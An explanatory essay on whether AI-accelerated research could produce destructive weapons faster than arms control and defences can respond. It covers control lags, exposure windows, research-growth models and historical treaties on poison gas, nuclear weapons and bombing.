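# Destructive technologies that arrive faster than arms control and defences can adapt

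## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. The first general treaty on nuclear testing, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, took effect on 10 October 1963, a little over eighteen years later. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but did not restrict underground tests or the bombs themselves. According to the US National Archives in *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, the talks lasted eight years, partly because checking compliance was technically difficult.

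A new weapon starts a race between the scientists and engineers who make it, the governments that negotiate limits on it, and the doctors, engineers and armed forces who build protection against it. The makers of the atomic bomb finished years ahead of the other two groups. Nobody used the bomb in war again over the next eighteen years, but there was no treaty or working defence to prevent its use. The concern is that AI could greatly speed up the making of several weapons at about the same time, while speeding up negotiation and protection much less.

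### Terms

Arms control, in its broadest sense, is any agreed limit between states on developing, testing, making, holding, transferring or using weapons. An example is the 1963 treaty, which limited only testing. Many writers use the term more narrowly. EUNPDC, the European Union's network of research institutes on disarmament, describes arms control as negotiated limits or reductions meant to keep a stable balance between military powers. Michael Krepon's *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) collects definitions from the field's founding years. The best known, by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin in 1961, starts from interests that enemies share: avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the cost and risk of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Robert Bowie's definition from the same period covers any agreement among powers to regulate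 their military capability "or potential", so it can include limits on weapons that nobody has built yet.

Disarmament, non-proliferation and the laws of war are distinct from arms control, though they overlap with it in practice. Disarmament aims to eliminate one category of weapons or all of them, as EUNPDC's *Theoretical foundations* explains. In a 1987 treaty, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union undertook to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Non-proliferation aims to stop weapons spreading to more states, as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear weapons. The laws of war govern how the parties to a conflict fight. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that works to uphold them, describes them as rules that protect people who take no part in the fighting and restrict the means and methods of warfare. The duty to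 spare civilians applies whether an attacker uses a rifle or a drone, so some law already covers any new weapon. But this general duty does not limit how many drones a state may build.

Verification means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations, as a panel of government experts defined it for the United Nations (2007). It can be more or less intrusive. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Washington and Moscow first discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. They settled for a partial ban that each side could monitor from outside with its own sensors and intelligence. The 1987 missile treaty, by contrast, let inspectors into missile bases and the sites where the missiles were to be destroyed.

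Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Under EU export law, as summarised on EUR-Lex, it includes software and know-how as well as physical goods. For example, a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory could both use equipment that makes DNA to order. Compliance with agreements on such technology is hard to verify. The United Nations panel warned that inspectors may be unable to detect some attempts to develop dual-use items in breach of an agreement, or to confirm that what they have found is illicit.

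The offence-defence balance is the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of stopping it. Suppose a defender can stop a $1,000 drone only with a $10,000 interceptor. An attacker with a much smaller budget can then exhaust the defence, so the balance favours offence.

Control lag is the period from a weapon's first use or successful test to the first binding international rule on it. For nuclear weapons, the lag was eighteen years if measured to the test ban. It was just under sixteen if measured to the Antarctic Treaty, which, according to the German foundation KAS, took effect in June 1961 and banned nuclear explosions on that continent. The exposure window is the period in which a weapon is usable but there is no effective defence against it and no effective limit on it.

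A hypothetical example shows why relative speed matters. Suppose work on a weapon, a defence and a treaty starts on the same day, and the weapon takes ten years, the defence fifteen and the treaty twenty. The exposure window, from the weapon's arrival to the defence's, is five years. If all three go ten times faster, the window shrinks to six months. If only the weapon goes ten times faster, the window grows to fourteen years. Often, though, nobody starts on a defence or a treaty until the weapon has appeared. The window then lasts as long as the response takes, however quickly the weapon was developed, and faster research does harm because many windows are open at once.

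The word "effective" matters in that definition because the 1963 treaty ended the control lag for nuclear weapons but did not protect any city from attack. Arguably, the exposure window that opened in 1945 has never closed, and states have relied on threats of retaliation to deter attack.

### The argument that AI widens the gap

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the fullest general statement of the worry in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI systems take over research, including research on AI, and improve very quickly. They discuss weapons as one of several challenges, alongside seizures of power and loss of control over AI.

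MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the premise that AI will speed up research. Human research effort grows by a few per cent a year, while the research-relevant work AI systems can do grows many times faster. Once the two are of similar size, total research effort grows roughly as fast as AI's contribution. They conclude that a century's worth of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not, if developers keep scaling up AI and governments do not agree to slow it down.

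*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that destructive technologies will be among the results, and gives four examples. Designers could make pathogens that spread faster than natural ones, resist treatment, lie dormant for longer and kill nearly everyone they infect; for comparison, the Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population. Swarms of small autonomous drones could carry explosives or poison, and the paper estimates that one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. States could expand their nuclear arsenals by orders of magnitude without any new science if they had economies in which robots build factories and more robots. Atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical technique for building objects by guiding individual molecules into place, could produce medicines and computer chips, but also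 the other weapons on the list and some that nobody has thought of.

The next premise is that institutions do not speed up as much as technology, because faster research does not make people think faster. If everything sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. The Manhattan Project would then begin three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in that crisis, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would probably have been different and much riskier. For decision-makers, the compressed decade would be like a century of change at the normal rate during which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

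Fixed procedures add to the delay. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company had announced its final trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring fifteen days' public notice may have been part of the reason. If such a rule could delay a vaccine during a pandemic, treaty bodies might not waive theirs for a weapon that has not yet been built.

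This is an instance of what legal scholars call the pacing problem, in which technologies develop faster than the laws and norms that govern them. As a result, some activities fall under rules written for older technology, and others under no rules at all. One response is soft law, meaning standards and codes of conduct that are quick to write but have no legal force. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, the law professor Gary Marchant defends soft law for AI as far from perfect but better than the alternatives. It is unclear whether rivals would trust a voluntary code when their survival is at stake.

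*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes from these premises that the yearly risk of a global catastrophe would rise significantly and stay higher for many years. The risk could rise because weapons become more destructive, as in the four examples, or because someone becomes more likely to use them. A nuclear state with a truly effective missile defence could strike first without fearing retaliation, and a leading power that expected its rivals to build such a defence might feel pressure to attack before they finished. Rapid growth could also let one great power overtake another, and the one losing its lead might prefer to fight while still ahead.

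Schelling described the underlying fear in 1958, in a passage EUNPDC quotes. A householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he suspects the other is about to. A new technology that gives an advantage to whoever moves first puts states in much the same position.

A rise in yearly risk does not by itself make the future more dangerous overall. If a century of new technology carries a total risk of catastrophe of about 10 per cent, the yearly risk is roughly 0.1 per cent. If the same technology arrives in ten years, the yearly risk rises to about 1 per cent, but the total stays near 10 per cent. Compression raises the total only if people handle each danger less well when they have less time for it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that institutions are slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue only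 that faster progress brings difficulties of its own, not that it is worse than the normal kind.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that governments can leave some problems until advanced AI can help with diplomacy and defence, but not the problem of new weapons, which may arrive before AI that can manage them. New treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and much cleverer AI advisers might not shorten that by much.

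### Where people disagree

Research may not accelerate that much. AI systems can supply a great deal of thought, but research also needs experiments, equipment and waiting, and a human drug trial can only be sped up so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this but reply that the overall pace depends on the average field, not the slowest one. They add that abundant thought would let researchers learn more from each experiment, and that simulations could replace some experiments. This is a reasonable answer about progress in general, but it helps less with weapons, because a century of mathematics done in a decade does not produce a pathogen or a drone. The relevant speed is that of the fields in which people build and test weapons, and of the fields that produce protection.

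Forecasts of AI progress also vary. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or, if AI began to speed up AI research, accelerate dramatically. They also report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out this risk is weak evidence for it, but a company that waited for strong evidence might get it too late. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people unprotected.

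Another dispute is whether faster progress would improve weapons more than defences. Advances in biology produce vaccines as well as pathogens, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists defences that people could install or stockpile now, including better protective equipment, systems that detect new pathogens, and far-ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air. The pessimistic case is that an attacker may need only one release, while a defender has to equip whole populations beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a drone swarm currently costs much less to build and operate than protection against it, but cheap automated manufacturing could lower the defender's costs too. Better protection also doesn't always make people safer, as the missile defence example shows.

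The last disagreement is about whether treaties change what states do. As evidence that they do, EUNPDC cites John F. Kennedy's warning in 1963 that as many as 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and EUNPDC credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The comparison is only suggestive, since Kennedy was expressing a fear, not reporting a measured trend, and some states may have held back because an ally protected them or because the bomb cost too much. As evidence against treaties, EUNPDC cites the widespread use of anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions in the war in Ukraine, although separate treaties ban them. But Russia never joined either treaty, so its conduct is better evidence that some states stay out of treaties than that members ignore them.

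States can also leave treaties. The 1963 test ban allows any party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The 1987 missile treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of cheating. Mayhew and colleagues observe that by April 2026 the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia had expired with nothing to replace it. A sceptic can conclude that treaties hold only while the great powers would have restrained themselves anyway. Slow negotiation would then do little harm, and the outcome would depend on defences and the threat of retaliation. But if treaties do restrain states that would otherwise have gone ahead, every year of delay in reaching one does harm.

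## How faster research becomes new weapons, and which steps stay slow

The time negotiators and defenders have to respond depends on how quickly a scientific finding becomes a weapon that an armed force can use. People have to design the weapon, test it, build it in quantity and train with it. AI can greatly shorten some of this work but hardly shortens other parts.

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence of nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb about six and a half years later, in July 1945. At ten times the speed, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, this would have taken around 200 days. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, began only in 1942. For more than half of the period, physicists were still working out whether a bomb was feasible, and governments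 were deciding whether to pay for one. Faster thinking could have saved much of that time. But most of the project's money went on huge plants to produce enriched uranium and plutonium, and someone would still have had to build them.

### From finding to fielded weapon

AI has already sped up some of the science behind weapons. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, compare recent AI results with what an analyst around 2010 or 2015 would have forecast from the rate of progress at the time. At that rate, predictions of protein structure would not have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. An AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until 2045. Weather resembles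 the complex physics that weapon designers simulate. AI also identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, when researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year.

These gains are mostly in prediction. A chemist still has to make a predicted compound, and an engineer has to test whether it works in tank armour or on a hypersonic missile.

AI helps most where a right answer is easy to recognise. Generous and colleagues give the example of half a dozen mathematicians looking for a way to break codes. At $20,000 a month each, they would cost more than a million dollars a year and might produce one promising idea in that time. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so the search is worthwhile even if each candidate has a tiny chance of success. Generous and colleagues say the same of designing shaped charges, which are explosives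 formed to pierce armour. That seems more doubtful, because a simulation can score a design quickly, but engineers have to fire the charge to find out whether the simulation was right.

Testing is harder to speed up. US law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions (Steckler, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, 2026). The Navy signed the contract for the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012. It first flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. Defences go through the same process. The contract for the army's THAAD missile defence system was signed in 1992, but the system was not fielded until 2008, after years of failed tests that its maker blamed on rushed development and poor quality control. AI could help engineers learn more from each test and perhaps run fewer of them, but it can't shorten the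 test flights themselves.

Governments can also save time by testing less. Before 2022 Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system, and it has since cut this to as little as two weeks. Designs also change quickly at the front. When jamming cut the radio link between pilot and drone, manufacturers connected the two with a fibre-optic cable, or added software that keeps the drone on a target the pilot has already chosen. Units test new versions in combat, and "if something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler. Russia works in a similar way. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, describes continuous upgrades to the Lancet attack drone through early 2026, including better antennas, warheads and video links.

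This works because a failed drone costs little. Nobody can develop a nuclear warhead that way. Generous and colleagues report that even modest changes to American warheads, made in life extension programmes, typically take a decade. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020, and the Navy plans to finish it in 2031. If AI showed an opponent how to defeat such a system, the United States might need ten years to modify it, and Generous and colleagues are unsure whether a credible modification would exist.

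Production depends on factories, parts and labour. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, most of an existing design, so a shortage of research was not the main problem. Steckler blames slow contracting, poor choices by the committee that selected the aircraft, and a weak industrial base. Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month with cheap Chinese parts and workers who earn about a tenth of American wages. The AI boom can also make parts harder to get. Blue Water Autonomy, which builds unmanned ships, competes for engines with the builders of AI data centres, who want the same ones for their generators. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the lead time for a new high-tech factory at one to three years, though they expect robots that build factories to shorten it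 eventually.

Armed forces then have to learn to use their new weapons. The United States agreed in May 2023 to the transfer of F-16 fighters to Ukraine. The first arrived in August 2024, and Ukrainian pilots needed several more months before they could fly them consistently. Pilots of small attack drones need roughly three months to become minimally effective. Better autonomy should reduce the training needed, but only if commanders trust it. During the 2024 fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, a US warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because he was unsure about relying on it in combat.

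A state that copies a weapon can skip much of the early work. In summer 2025, SpektreWorks, an American firm with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for the LUCAS attack drone, whose design came from Iran's Shahed. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later. A weapon that takes one country years of research may therefore take another only months to copy, if it is simple enough to build.

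### How much research a century of progress needs

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast of a century's progress in a decade on a standard formula from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, measured in researchers, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The formula includes two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so a hundred times as many researchers make only about thirty times as much progress. The paper sets λ, the exponent for this effect, at 0.75. Ideas also get harder to find as technology advances, because people find the easy ones first. The paper sets β, which measures this second effect, at 2.4.

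Research effort has grown by about 4 per cent a year. With these values, technology improves by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires ten times that rate. To reach the faster rate immediately, effort must jump by a factor of about 21.5, since 21.5 to the power 0.75 is ten. To sustain it as ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year, which multiplies it by about 29 over ten years. In total, effort must increase by a factor of roughly 600.

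Physical bottlenecks raise the requirement. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat research as a mixture of thought, weighted at 70 per cent, and physical work and equipment, weighted at 30 per cent. If the physical part does not grow at all, the initial jump has to be 3.7 times larger and thought has to grow by about 57 per cent a year. Together these amount to a factor of around 7,400, and the paper allows for 10,000. In its conservative scenario, total research effort grows far more than this, increasing ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

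The weak point is the assumption that enough thought can always make up for missing laboratories. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more pessimistic scenario, in which people run out of tasks they can do in parallel and must do the rest one after another. Increasing effort ten-million-fold then speeds up progress only about thirteen times, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that their case is no longer clear in this scenario. Weapons development looks more like this than mathematics does, because each prototype must be built before it can be tested, and the next one has to wait for the results.

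In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are more doubtful that AI can yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in their tests.

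These dates are for when research becomes cheap. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow a few more years for that research to turn into technology.

### What uneven speed does to the exposure window

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a weapon takes ten years to develop and field, and the defence against it takes fourteen. Work on both starts on the same day, so the exposure window is four years. The defence needs four years of research and ten of deployment. One version of the weapon needs eight years of research and two of production, while the other needs two years of research and eight of production.

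| What speeds up tenfold | Weapon ready (years) | Defence ready (years) | Exposure window (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Everything | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Research only, research-heavy weapon | 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 | 0.4 + 10 = 10.4 | 7.6 |
| Research only, production-heavy weapon | 0.2 + 8 = 8.2 | 0.4 + 10 = 10.4 | 2.2 |

Whether faster research does damage while other steps stay slow depends on the weapon. Making research ten times faster cuts nine-tenths of the research time for both the weapon and its defence. The window in which the weapon exists without a defence therefore grows by 0.9 times the difference in their research years if the weapon needs more research, and shrinks by that amount if it needs less.

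Developing a new way to break codes is nearly all research, while replacing the codes on the world's computers is mostly deployment. Faster research would therefore lengthen the time during which codes still in use can be broken. It would do much less to speed up the creation of a missile submarine fleet, which is mostly a matter of construction.

In the example, defenders start early. If they instead wait until the weapon appears, faster research shortens the window for either version from 14 years to 10.4.

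### The diffusion objection

Sceptics think that adoption will hold everything else back. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and deciding to use them each have their own speed limit. Large economic and social effects would therefore take decades, as they did with electricity. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, identifies a further step in the argument, that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the last one. In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan cites an early estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

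Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, has a similar theory about weapons. As Steckler summarises it, how fast a military adopts a technology depends on money and on how much the organisation must change to use it at scale. In ChinaTalk's interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz says the history of military innovation contradicts the assumption that a technical breakthrough amounts to government adoption. Steckler gives the example of the US Army taking twelve years to replace its fitness test. The army also kept pairing Apache helicopters with the ageing Shadow drone until 2025, although some units had been leaving the drones at home when they deployed.

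This is a strong objection to the idea that AI will soon transform whole armies, but it is weaker against the concern about exposure windows. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves give one reason in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their forecast about jobs depends on slow diffusion, but their view of misuse does not, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. A terrorist group doesn't have to reform its procurement or doctrine first. It does need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to tighten control of those steps now.

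Some state weapons don't need wide adoption either. A single specially trained air unit dropped the atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. The organisational change that Horowitz describes is large when an army spreads thousands of drones across its units, but much smaller when a small specialist force can operate the weapon.

Slow diffusion also holds back defenders. It accounts for the ten years of deployment in the illustration, and a defence that has to reach every hospital or household involves far more organisations than an attack does. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly institutions change, some windows of vulnerability will last longer than a technologist would expect. Kapoor and colleagues treat such bottlenecks as problems to work on. For example, they ask what stands in the way of doing part of the testing of new medicines on computers, since clinical trials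 slow those medicines down.

Horowitz worries that American companies might lead in AI while their government adopts it slowly, and that China might develop it later but put it to use faster. A state that fears adopting AI more slowly than a rival has a reason to cut back on testing. In May 2025 the Pentagon reduced the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent.

War removes many of the obstacles, as Ukraine's two-week approvals show. Steckler expects that a total war with a rival such as China would lower most of the barriers he lists, because leaders would speed up reviews and commanders would accept more risk. Building factories, replacing Chinese parts and setting up new training would still take time, and he warns that a country that doesn't begin this work until war breaks out may be too late.

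## How long arms control has taken after a weapon appeared

Governments have sometimes written a rule for a weapon before anyone used it in war. More often they have taken years or decades, and for some weapons they still have no rule. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) traces attempts at control from ancient India to the present, and many of the dates below come from it.

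The table measures the control lag from a weapon's first use to the year the treaty entered into force, because a treaty is not binding until then. A minus sign means the rule came before the weapon's first use. Where the first rule was narrow, the table also gives a later, broader one.

| Weapon | First use or test | First rule signed | In force | First verified limit | Control lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
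| Explosive bullets | 1863 | 1868 | 1868 | none | 5 |
| Poison gas | 1914 | 1899 (gas shells); 1925 (all use in war) | 1900; 1928 | 1997 | −14; 14 |
| Bombing from aircraft | 1911 | 1907 (undefended towns); 1977 (general rules) | 1910; 1978 | none | −1; 67 |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | 1914 | 1930 | 1930 | none | 16 |
| Biological weapons | 1915 | 1925 | 1928 | none | 13 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1963 | 1963 | 1970 | 18 |
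| Multiple-warhead missiles | 1968 | 1991 (cap per missile); 1993 (ban on land-based ones) | 1994; never | 1994 | 26; open after 58 |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1862 | 1980 | 1983 | none | 121 |
| Cluster munitions | 1940 | 2008 | 2010 | none | 70 |
| Anti-satellite weapons | 1959 | none | none | none | open after 67 |
| Cyber weapons | 2010 | none | none | none | open after 16 |

Several of the starting dates are debatable. The count for explosive bullets starts with the Russian army's first design, for biological weapons with German agents who infected livestock during the First World War, and for mines with those that Confederate troops buried in the American Civil War. For anti-satellite weapons it starts with a test in which an American missile passed close to a satellite, and for cyber weapons with the discovery of Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant.

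In 1968 the United States first tested missiles carrying several warheads that could each hit a different target, and it deployed them from 1970. START I, a treaty between Washington and Moscow, limited each missile to ten warheads. START II would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, but it never took effect.

A limit counts as verified here if it restricts making or holding the weapon and the parties agreed on a way to check it. Only three of the eleven weapons have ever had a verified limit. In 1970, 25 years after the first nuclear bomb, the Non-Proliferation Treaty made international inspection compulsory for members without nuclear weapons. Verified limits on multiple-warhead missiles took 26 years and have since expired. Those on gas took 83 years. The mine and cluster munition treaties require members to report on the destruction of their stocks but do not provide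 for routine inspections, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors.

### How the median changes with what is counted

Nine of the eleven weapons have had a binding rule of some kind, with a median lag of 16 years after the weapon appeared. This figure depends heavily on which rules and weapons count.

| What counts as the rule | Median, weapons with a rule only | Median, open cases included |
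|---|---|---|
| The first rule of any kind | 16 | 18 |
| The later rule where the table gives two | 17 | 67 |
| The same, counted from first large-scale use | 16.5 | 44 |
| The first limit on testing, making or holding | 65 | 83 |

In the last column, the open cases rank after all the others, as if they will never end. This is the most pessimistic assumption. If states agreed this year on rules for all three open cases in the second row, that row's median would be 18 instead of 67.

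Leaving out the open cases is still a mistake, because it makes arms control look faster than it is. Anti-satellite weapons, for example, have gone 67 years without a treaty of their own, but a median based on completed cases excludes them.

Changing the starting date barely affects the median lag of the completed cases, but it changes individual lags a great deal. The lag for mines falls from 121 years to 44 if it is counted from the Second World War, when armies first laid them in huge numbers. If biological weapons are counted from Japan's main germ attacks in China, the 1925 rule came first, taking effect twelve years before those attacks began.

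The result changes most when rules that only restrict use are left out. The early treaties restricted how armies used a weapon in war but allowed them to make and store it. Six of the weapons eventually got a limit on testing, making or holding them, after a median of 65 years. Explosive bullets never got one, so they become an open case. Bombing and submarine attacks are excluded from this count because they are ways of fighting, not weapons.

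Even these figures make arms control look faster than it has been, because the list consists mostly of weapons that states tried to control. No treaty has ever banned the machine gun, for example. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception in relations between states, so most weapons on a list of every important weapon would still be uncontrolled.

Eleven cases are too few to predict how long the next rule will take. But the shortest wait after a weapon appeared was five years, which is half of the decade in which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of progress. A wait of 17 years would last longer than that decade.

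### Poison gas

The taboo against poison in war is much older than industrial chemistry. In 1675 France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed not to use poisoned bullets, which Nonproliferation eLearning's *The Beginning of Arms Control* counts as the first international limit on chemical weapons. At the Hague conference of 1899, states renounced shells meant to spread asphyxiating gas, which no army had yet used in war.

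The rule failed within months of the start of the First World War. French troops tried tear gas grenades in August 1914. Germany fired 3,000 shells containing an irritant at British troops that October, and 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions in January 1915. None of these attacks had much effect, and in the January attack the chemical turned to liquid in the cold. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the enemy trenches. The cloud killed or injured 6,000 French troops.

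Britain and France protested that Germany had broken the law. Germany replied that the 1899 declaration covered only gas delivered by projectiles, and that it had used canisters. Germany read the text correctly, but it had also fired gas shells. Britain released chlorine at Loos a few months later, and soon both sides were openly breaking the rule by firing gas from artillery.

Scharre and Lamberth attribute the collapse of the ban on gas largely to ignorance of what gas could do. The ban was agreed before anyone had tested gas in battle, so no one knew whether it would win the war. The armies were desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches, and gas might have done so. Germany also feared that France would use it first. American newspapers had falsely reported that the French had a poison gas shell, which may have strengthened that fear.

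In the First World War, the warring powers developed 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells, but gas caused an estimated 90,000 deaths, less than 1 per cent of the total. Soldiers with masks and protective clothing usually survived.

States then spent most of the century rebuilding the rule. A 1922 treaty against gas never took effect because France did not ratify it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war and, for the first time, of bacteriological ones. It did not prohibit making or storing them, and many governments declared that it would no longer bind them if an enemy used gas first, so in practice it banned only first use.

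The major powers entered the Second World War with large stocks of gas and hardly used them on the battlefield. Japan did use gas against China, which had none to retaliate with, and Germany murdered people with it in the Holocaust. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force from 1997, finally banned making and holding chemical weapons and created an inspectorate to verify compliance. By 2022 its members had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks, and the United States destroyed the last of them in 2023. However, Syria used gas on its own people before and after it joined the convention.

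### Nuclear weapons

Planning for nuclear arms control began before the first bomb was built. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, argued that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, they thought only international agreements to prevent secret research and surprise attack could provide lasting security. Their estimate of the lead was about right, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

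Their ideas led to the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in 1946. It proposed an international agency with a monopoly over nearly all work on atomic energy and the right to inspect any country. Baruch drew on a report, written mostly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, that had deliberately avoided the question of punishment to avoid suggesting mistrust of Moscow. OSTI's *International Control* recounts that Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" penalties that no power could veto in the Security Council.

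The Soviet Union replied with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban the weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of ratification, and any system of control would remain subject to the veto, according to an American government paper published by ICAAD, a human rights group. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspectors while America still had the bomb. Only the United States had any bombs, so the Soviet plan would have required it to disarm before anyone could check on its rival.

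The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But Moscow could still veto them in the Security Council, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains. Better drafting probably would not have saved the plan. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* argues that the Soviet Union was already working hard on its own bomb and had no interest in giving it up.

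Radioactive fallout prompted the next serious attempt at arms control. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the State Department's account, reproduced in *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, designers expected the force of eight million tons of TNT and got about fifteen million. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and the people of a nearby atoll. Talks on a test ban opened in May 1955, and public alarm kept them going through years of deadlock over inspections.

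The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a stronger reason to finish negotiating a test ban. There were also a record 178 nuclear tests that year (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy about inspections in December, but the dispute over them ended only when the two governments settled for a partial ban. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and agreed on a text within ten days.

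The treaty stopped its three original members from testing in the open air, but France and China did not join, and it did not slow the arms race. The United States carried out more than half of its tests between 1945 and 1980 underground, after the treaty.

Limits on nuclear forces themselves came in 1972, when the SALT I agreements froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. The agreements did not limit warheads per missile, although the United States had been deploying multiple-warhead missiles for two years. One missile could carry up to ten warheads, so both arsenals grew enormously despite the freeze. SALT II, signed in 1979, addressed this problem, but President Carter withdrew it from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's account, real arms control "became possible only when it was no longer necessary".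 The first warhead limits to take effect were those of START I, in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

### Which rules held

An early rule can still fail. The rules on bombing and on submarines were in force when the Second World War began, and both collapsed.

In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany still bombed Poland heavily, arguing that the 1907 rule protected only undefended cities and that Warsaw was defended. Poland could do little in return. Hitler was more careful with Britain, which had its own bombers, and at first kept any decision on terror attacks for himself. On the night of 24 August 1940, some German crews got lost and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and both sides later attacked each other's cities deliberately.

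The submarine rules of 1930 and 1936 required a submarine to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to get the ship's crew to safety. But a submarine on the surface is easy to ram or shell, and it has no room for another ship's crew. Germany began the Second World War under orders to comply and relaxed them within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

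Yet the same governments left their gas in storage. One explanation is that gas was of little use against troops with masks, so governments gave up almost nothing by not using it. The record on explosive bullets fits this explanation well. Armies now routinely fire small exploding rounds that the 1868 text prohibits, but they do not generally use bullets designed to explode inside a person, which have little extra military value.

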